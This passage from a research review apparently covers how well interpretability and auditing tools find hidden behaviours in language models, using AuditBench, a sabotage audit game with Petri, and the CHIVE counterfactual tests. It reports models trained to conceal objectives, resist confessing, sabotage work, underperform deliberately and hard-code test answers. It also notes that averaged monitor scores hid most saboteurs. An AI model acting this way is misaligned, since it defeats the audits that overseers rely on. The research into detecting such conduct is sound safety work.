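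The tools that read or change activations did worse. These were SAEs, two kinds of steering, the logit lens, and Activation Oracles, which answer questions about activations. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the models that were easiest to audit, which were trained on documents and given the milder training against confession. They lowered it by three to four percentage points on models given the stronger training against confession. SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any type of model.

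Some successes are not visible in the averages. One model was sceptical of AI regulation only when the conversation turned to specific laws. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat and in 8 with an SAE, because features for AI governance and criticism of government prompted it to ask about policy. The SAE was still not the best tool for this model, as the agent succeeded in 14 runs with Activation Oracles and in 15 with either raw text completion or supplied first words.

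*AuditBench* appeared before Anthropic published its NLAs and did not test them. Comparing NLAs with raw text completion on the same models would be useful, since both worked well on models that had learned from invented documents.

### Why a tool that reveals the answer may not help

Sheshadri and colleagues refined their tools by checking whether the output contained evidence of the hidden behaviour. Some tools passed this check but did not help the agent, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap. For example, a tool's output might contain the evidence 90 per cent of the time, but the agent might use the tool in only a third of its runs and draw the right conclusion from two-thirds of the evidence it sees. The tool would then lead to the answer in 20 per cent of runs (0.9 × 1/3 × 2/3).

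The investigation transcripts show losses at each of these steps. In two-thirds of the runs where agents were offered raw text completion without a helper, they never used it. When agents could supply the first words of a reply, they often chose words that the model would probably have written anyway, which revealed nothing.

Agents also sometimes saw the evidence but misunderstood it. One model cheated on programming tests by hard-coding the expected answers. An SAE showed features for the format of programming competitions in this model, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and did not check for cheating. In another case, the Petri transcripts directly described the model's growing cheerfulness, but agents mistook it for flattery.

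A tool can even make an agent perform worse by distracting it. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target model about a third as often as agents without them, and half of these agents used their questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. Agents with the summaries found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them, but found a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60. Steering towards honesty did more harm, because the steered models often reported faults they did not have and the agents then investigated those faults.

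Agents more capable than Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, may make better use of the same tools, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow. For now, checking only a tool's output overestimates how much the tool will help in an investigation.

### Are planted faults too easy to find?

Planted faults might be easier to find than natural ones. Researchers create them with brief training on one subject, and Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Minder and colleagues in which such training left readable traces in a small part of the model's activations. A fault that develops over months of ordinary training could be spread more widely. The invented documents also make planted faults easier to find, because a real training set is unlikely to include a paper explaining what is wrong with the model.

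*AuditBench* gives this objection some support. Averaged across tools, agents caught 51.3 per cent of the easiest models, which were trained on documents, but only 22.2 per cent of the hardest, which were trained on demonstrations and were trained more strongly not to confess. On the hardest models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours, so the difference came from the training. Nobody knows which kind of training best resembles the way faults arise naturally, so Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on many kinds of planted model.

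Planted faults can still show what a method misses. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a shortened version of Anthropic's own audit on what should have been easy targets. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, but not to evade an audit. They mixed these with two harmless versions. Petri ran about 2,100 test conversations with each model, and a researcher who did not know which models were which had two hours to study the results.

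The researcher classified all five correctly, but Petri's overall reports and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual conversations had almost always flagged the sabotage, but Petri lost that information when it combined thousands of them. If, hypothetically, ten of 2,100 conversations scored 10 for misbehaviour and the rest scored 2, the average would be 2.04. The researcher caught the other two saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

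This game was harder than a real audit in one respect, because the harmless versions misbehaved more than the Claude models that Anthropic releases. Treutlein and colleagues note that the saboteurs would otherwise have been trivial to spot.

A method that fails to find a planted fault has a real weakness, but finding one is weaker evidence that the method would find a natural fault. A method that finds concealed faults may also fail on other kinds of deception. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a game by Taylor and colleagues in which auditors who could only talk to the models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming. Anthropic reports that tools that read activations gave agents no advantage in predicting the results of experiments on behaviours that nobody had planted.

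### Finding the objective does not remove it

These games end when the auditor submits a report on what is wrong with the model. They leave the model's weights unchanged, so a developer still has to correct the problem.

A developer who retrains a model on good answers only to the prompts that exposed a hidden behaviour might accidentally make the model confess less without removing the behaviour. *AuditBench* did this on purpose, training its models on the prompts that had produced confessions and including new demonstrations of each hidden behaviour to preserve it. The models then confessed far less often but still showed the behaviours.

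Retraining can work when researchers can measure the whole problem. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents devise training methods and data to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery. The best methods reduced them significantly and mostly preserved the models' general abilities. Public benchmarks already existed for those failures, but nobody can build a benchmark for a hidden objective until someone finds it. An audit could identify the objective so that researchers can measure whether retraining reduces it.

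The planted Haiku model would allow a good test of whether retraining removes an objective or only suppresses particular answers. A developer could retrain the model to drop half of its 47 habits, then measure the other half. Those should weaken too if the objective is gone, and remain if only particular answers were suppressed. Outside researchers could try this on Anthropic's open replication of the planted model.

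### Outside assessors at OpenAI

Most of the audits described so far involved a company's own staff or models that anyone can download. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the outside organisations that would examine its models and safeguards.

Interpretability is central only to Goodfire's part. According to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Goodfire's researchers will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models to monitor training runs and find faults in them. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety, but Goodfire will also publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. It may still be the arrangement most likely to lead to corrections, because the people who receive the findings can change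 the training.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, starting in early December, of the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour. The reviewers are from Transluce, which also developed Monitor, the tool that corrected the comparison of 9.11 with 9.8. They can read the models' unedited chains of thought and use some of their own tools, but the announcement does not mention access to activations.

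The terms also limit what the public will learn. OpenAI can ask for the removal of confidential information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than that, and Transluce also says its access is not comparable to that level.

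The assessors will have no known answers to check their findings against, so if they find nothing, the models may be sound or the assessors may have missed something. OpenAI could find out how much they miss by adding a few models with planted faults to the set, without telling the assessors which ones they are.

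## Testing whether the tools help predict a model's behaviour

Researchers can partly check an explanation even without a planted fault, because a claim about why a model did something implies what it would do if the prompt were different. How well an explanation helps people predict this is called its counterfactual simulatability. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* tested models' explanations of their own outputs in this way. The explanations helped users predict how news summaries would change, but left a lot of room for improvement on medical suggestions.

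*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) applied the same standard to tools that read activations. Earlier tests of this kind mostly used hints that researchers had planted in prompts. This team instead built CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), a system that looks for odd behaviour in ordinary use and finds the causes by experiment.

### Finding a cause by editing the prompt

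CHIVE works in four steps:

1. It runs the target model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collects 30 responses to each.
2. An investigator, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30 per cent of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question that detects the behaviour in a single response.
3. The investigator runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each one it edits the prompt and collects 30 new responses, and another model answers the yes-or-no question for each response.
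4. A separate copy of Opus reviews the experiments and scores how well they support the investigator's explanation.

An investigation costs about $1.90 in model fees. One of them concerned Google's Gemma 3 27B, which had to explain a script containing this function:

```
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

`Math.random()` returns a number from 0 up to but not including 1. `randomNum(10, 2)` multiplies that number by 10, rounds it down to a whole number from 0 to 9, and adds 2, so the result is between 2 and 11. Gemma usually described these steps correctly but then gave the range as 2 to 9, as if `max` were the upper limit. The investigator tried the following edits, among others.

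| Prompt | Responses with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| Original, with `max` and `min` | 87% |
| Parameters renamed `a` and `b` | 3% |
| Only `max` renamed, to `a` | 17% |
| Only `min` renamed, to `offset` | 7% |
| Parameters renamed `upper` and `lower` | 57% |
| Function shown without the rest of the script | 93% |
| Comment added to explain what the parameters do | 73% |
| Request to look for bugs | 43% |

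The error depends only on two parameter names that together suggest a range. A user could avoid it by renaming them, but this would not change Gemma, which would probably misread the next function with the same names.

The investigator's written explanation is less reliable than the measurements. The request to look for bugs halved the error rate, but the explanation lists it under the refuted hypothesis that Gemma was keeping quiet about a bug to seem helpful. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the explanations to be partly wrong, so they use only the measured results to test the tools.

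### How an activation oracle learns

The team turned the experiments into claims, such as "renaming the parameters to `a` and `b` would change how often the error occurs by at least 30 percentage points". They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and discarded anything in between. The gap matters because 30 responses give only a rough estimate. If the true rate is 50 per cent both before and after an edit, the typical chance difference between two batches is

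$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{30} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{30}} \approx 0.13$$

or 13 points. The false claims were hard to dismiss, since each came from an idea that the investigator had thought worth testing.

A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read the transcript and a claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads the target model's activations. The three tools were an NLA, which describes activations in English; an SAE with labelled features; and an activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations.

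Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, explain how to train one. The oracle starts as a copy of the target model. Its prompt contains a layer number, some placeholder tokens and a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, the program adds one activation $v_i$ from the target model to the oracle's own activation $h_i$ at each placeholder:

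$$h_i' = h_i + \|h_i\| \frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|}$$

The scaling gives the added activation the same length as the existing one. If $h_i$ is (3, 4), with length 5, and $v_i$ is (0, 20), the program scales $v_i$ to (0, 5) and adds it to $h_i$, which gives (3, 9).

The oracle then learns from about a million examples with known answers. Some are questions about the instructions the target model had received, such as what tone it was supposed to use. Others are yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement is true. In the largest group, the oracle has to predict up to 20 words before or after the place the activations came from. A program can generate these examples from any text. For a model with 8 billion weights, training took ten hours on one graphics processor.

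Oracles had matched or beaten the best existing method in three of four tests on models trained to hide something. But their developers warned that an oracle often guesses wrongly and is not trained to express uncertainty.

### No tool beat reading the transcript

The scores below are for 1,294 claims about Gemma. Each score is the chance that the predictor gives a random true claim a higher probability than a random false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with predictors from OpenAI and Google, in case Claude had an advantage in judging experiments that another Claude model had designed.

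| What the predictor had | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two of them made Gemini clearly worse. The team tried hard to find a setting where the tools would help, but found none. They allowed between two and ten calls, varied how many tokens each call covered, and for short transcripts gave the predictor the NLA's description of every token. They left Claude Fable 5 running overnight to improve the prompts and settings for each tool. They also tried a second target model, a reasoning model, and the 4,433 claims they had before filtering out vague or unreliable ones. Several members of the team had helped develop the oracles or the NLA,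 so they had little reason to want a negative result.

The predictor could not use a tool to change the prompt or the activations, because that would have meant running the experiment or something close to it. The test therefore doesn't cover steering, ablation or patching.

### The cue and the behaviour, but not the link

The tools changed the predictor's yes-or-no answer on 8 to 16 per cent of claims, mostly to a prediction that the edit would make no difference. With the NLA, accuracy rose from 74 to 81 per cent on false claims but fell from 73 to 63 per cent on true ones.

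In one case where the NLA helped, Gemma had recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't write text. The predictor had to judge the claim that adding "respond to user questions in natural language" to the requirements would change the recommendation. The NLA's descriptions contained nothing about the difference between models that write text and models that don't, so the predictor lowered its probability that the claim was true from 0.50 to 0.25. The edit did not change the recommendation.

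In another case, the NLA misled the predictor. A user asked what goals people set on Twitch, a video-streaming site, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions referred to famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. The descriptions may have been accurate about what the activations represented, but they pointed to the wrong cause.

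Karvonen and colleagues found that the tools' outputs almost always described both the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. The NLA's output stated that the part of the prompt caused the behaviour for only three of 479 true claims (0.6 per cent). Vaguer hints of a link appeared for 47 per cent of true claims and 30 per cent of false ones, but they added almost nothing to what the predictor could learn from the transcript.

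The link may be missing because activations don't contain it. The fish classifier from the start of this report shows how this could happen. A photograph of a fish in someone's hands gives the activation (3, 1) both before and after the repair to the weights. Removing the fingers changes the answer to no with the original weights, but the answer stays yes with the repaired ones. Nobody could tell from (3, 1) alone which would happen, because that depends on the weights applied to it. Karvonen and colleagues consider this explanation possible, but they also suggest that the activations may contain the link and that current tools fail to extract it.

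Bazzani and Mossing found further evidence that activations may lack this information. They gave a Qwen model 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside each correct answer, then one with the square beside a wrong answer. When Qwen got the last question wrong, a judge used an NLA description to decide whether the square had caused the error. Giving the NLA several layers and earlier tokens as input raised its scores on most tests but not on this one. Training beyond the first 100 rounds didn't help either.

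False details are a further problem. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, examined the NLA that the CHIVE team had used on Gemma. The text the model had read contradicted or failed to support 76 per cent of the NLA's claims. This figure may overstate the error rate, because a correct claim about the model's own plans would also count as unsupported. Even so, a judge who saw only a description could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates 98 per cent of the time. The descriptions can therefore be informative about the text but unreliable in their details, which makes it hard for a predictor to know which parts to use.

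### Oracles tested on ordinary reasoning

Five months before the CHIVE paper, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) reported similar trouble with oracles in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*. They tested the oracles on a Qwen model with 32 billion weights that had not been trained to hide anything. About half of the answers were too vague to check, such as "The model is uncertain about its calculations". Others were specific but wrong. For example, while Qwen worked on a problem about ice cubes in a frying pan, the oracle answered that Qwen was considering how many eggs two hens had laid.

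Correct answers were also hard to interpret. An oracle spends much of its training predicting nearby words, so it may recover the text from the activations and answer from that text alone. To test this, Jakkli and colleagues gave Qwen pairs of problems, one complete and one missing a necessary fact, and inserted identical sentences into its reasoning on both. An oracle that relied only on the text would give the same answer for both. The oracle did so in 53 of 54 cases, and it never identified the missing fact.

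In another test, Qwen had to answer arithmetic problems immediately, and the oracle had to report the number Qwen was about to give. The oracle kept replying "10" or "12", whether the correct answer was 138 or −8,369.

The oracle was better at detecting steering. When the researchers steered Qwen slightly towards talking like a pirate, the oracle mentioned the sea before a model reading Qwen's output detected any change. This may help explain why oracles do well on models with planted behaviours, since narrow training can have an effect similar to constant steering.

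*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) proposes feeding oracles activations from several layers and training them on text generated by the target model. The CHIVE team trained some oracles on similar additional data, but these did no better than the original.

### Searching a database instead

An oracle or an SAE is trained on a large collection of activations. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, tested whether this training adds anything to what an agent could find by searching such a collection directly. They stored 26 million activations from about 3,900 documents, along with the text around each activation. Their agent, HARP, runs on GPT-4o mini and is never given the text that produced the activation it has to explain.

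HARP finds the stored activations most similar to the target activation $a$ and reads the passages they came from. If several are about music, it averages those activations into a direction $u$ of length 1, then removes that direction from the target:

$$a' = a - (a \cdot u)\,u$$

It then searches again with $a'$, so that it can find a less prominent subject. If $a$ is (4, 3) and the music direction is (1, 0), the next search uses (0, 3).

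| Test on Gemma 2 9B | HARP | Activation oracle | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a named concept | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| The same, against closely related text | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Inferring the user's gender from a model trained to conceal it | 94% | 91% | 72% |
| Guessing a model's secret word, or a related one | 73% | 80% | 51% |

(The first two rows use the same 0.5-to-1 scale as the CHIVE scores.)

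According to the abstract, HARP outperforms oracles at eliciting secrets, but it did worse than they did on secret words, though it came close with a single search. The detection scores may overstate HARP's advantage, because HARP could use the most relevant token in each text, while the oracle received an average over all the tokens.

HARP also did better at listing the main subjects of a passage. It did badly on summaries of bills in the US Congress until the researchers added legal documents to its database. The researchers describe SAEs and oracles as lossy databases, which nobody can extend without retraining. However, each HARP query costs more than a query to either, because the agent makes several calls to a language model.

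All of these tests measure what information an activation contains. Nobody has yet tried HARP on the CHIVE claims, and since it also reads only activations, it may have the same difficulty with causes.

### What this means for system cards

Interpretability researchers often say their tools are most useful for suggesting hypotheses, which other methods can then test. The CHIVE team checked this against four published cases in which an NLA had helped explain a Claude model's behaviour, including the English prompts that received Russian replies. They described each behaviour, but not its cause, to two older Claude models and asked each model ten times for five possible explanations. For the language switching, Claude Opus 4.1 included the faulty training data among its first three guesses all ten times, and Opus 4.5 did so six times. Both models included each of the other three causes among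 their first three guesses at least eight times out of ten.

The researchers knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions, which may have helped. Even so, Anthropic could probably have got the idea to check its training data for translated prompts by asking a chatbot. CHIVE tests the harder task of choosing between plausible explanations.

In a blog post about the paper, Karvonen and colleagues give reasons to be cautious about their result. Most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes, whereas system cards cover behaviours such as a model writing code to fool its grader. More sophisticated behaviour may have clearer representations for the tools to find. Anyone can also settle a CHIVE claim without the tools, by running the model again. Auditors use the tools mainly where such a check is impossible, for example to find out whether a model suspected it was being tested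 but didn't say so.

Marks, who supervised the project, makes this point in a comment on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a forum post about the study. Researchers could in principle make a test more realistic and see whether the model behaves worse, but it is hard to build a realistic scenario in which a model could kill someone. Marks still considers CHIVE a fair test and became less confident in the tools. If they fail on simple causes that are easy to check, there is less reason to trust them when the cause can't be checked.

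System cards often describe what a model believed, for example that it saw bypassing its permissions as legitimate. Karvonen and colleagues point out that this is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed them without that belief, which is a causal claim. They conclude that such claims, when based on these tools, are only "suggestive evidence" and that developers should ideally confirm them by changing the prompt or the activations. They also recommend separating what a tool revealed from what the transcript already showed, which most case studies in system cards don't do.

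### Training models to predict themselves

The experiments were more useful as training data. The team showed a model one of its own responses, described an edit to the prompt, and trained it to answer whether the edit would change its behaviour. They trained a Qwen model with 8 billion weights on roughly 37,000 such questions, and another with 397 billion weights on roughly 40,000. Opus had investigated the smaller model, but the larger one had investigated itself, so the larger model's improvement could not have come from copying a stronger model.

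They then tested both models on a kind of question not in the training data. Each prompt contained a hint, which was either the user's opinion about who was at fault in a personal dispute or a suggested answer to an exam question. The model had to predict whether removing the hint would change its answer. These accuracies are calculated from the error rates in the paper, and guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

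| Model and type of hint | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8, reading the same transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller Qwen, user's opinion | 50% | 87% | 78% |
| Smaller Qwen, exam hint | 50% | 65% | 83% |
| Larger Qwen, user's opinion | 50% | 56% | 65% |
| Larger Qwen, exam hint | 59% | 72% | 80% |

Both models also improved on new CHIVE claims, including claims from simulated conversations unlike those in their training data. They did about as well as Opus 4.8 on these claims.

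The models probably improved by learning general patterns in how the target behaves, which an outside model can learn too, rather than through introspection. When the researchers trained a Llama model on the same data about the smaller Qwen model, it predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did. Likewise, Qwen trained on the data about Llama predicted Llama's behaviour as well as Llama did.

A yes-or-no prediction is useful only to someone who already suspects a cause, so the team also trained the models to explain their behaviour in their own words, with less success. The larger model's accuracy at recognising when a hint had influenced it rose from 59 to 68 per cent, but the smaller model's did not improve. When other models read these explanations before judging CHIVE claims, the weaker models' predictions improved and the stronger models' got worse. The explanations were confident and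 specific but often wrong, and the stronger models had already been doing well with the transcript alone.
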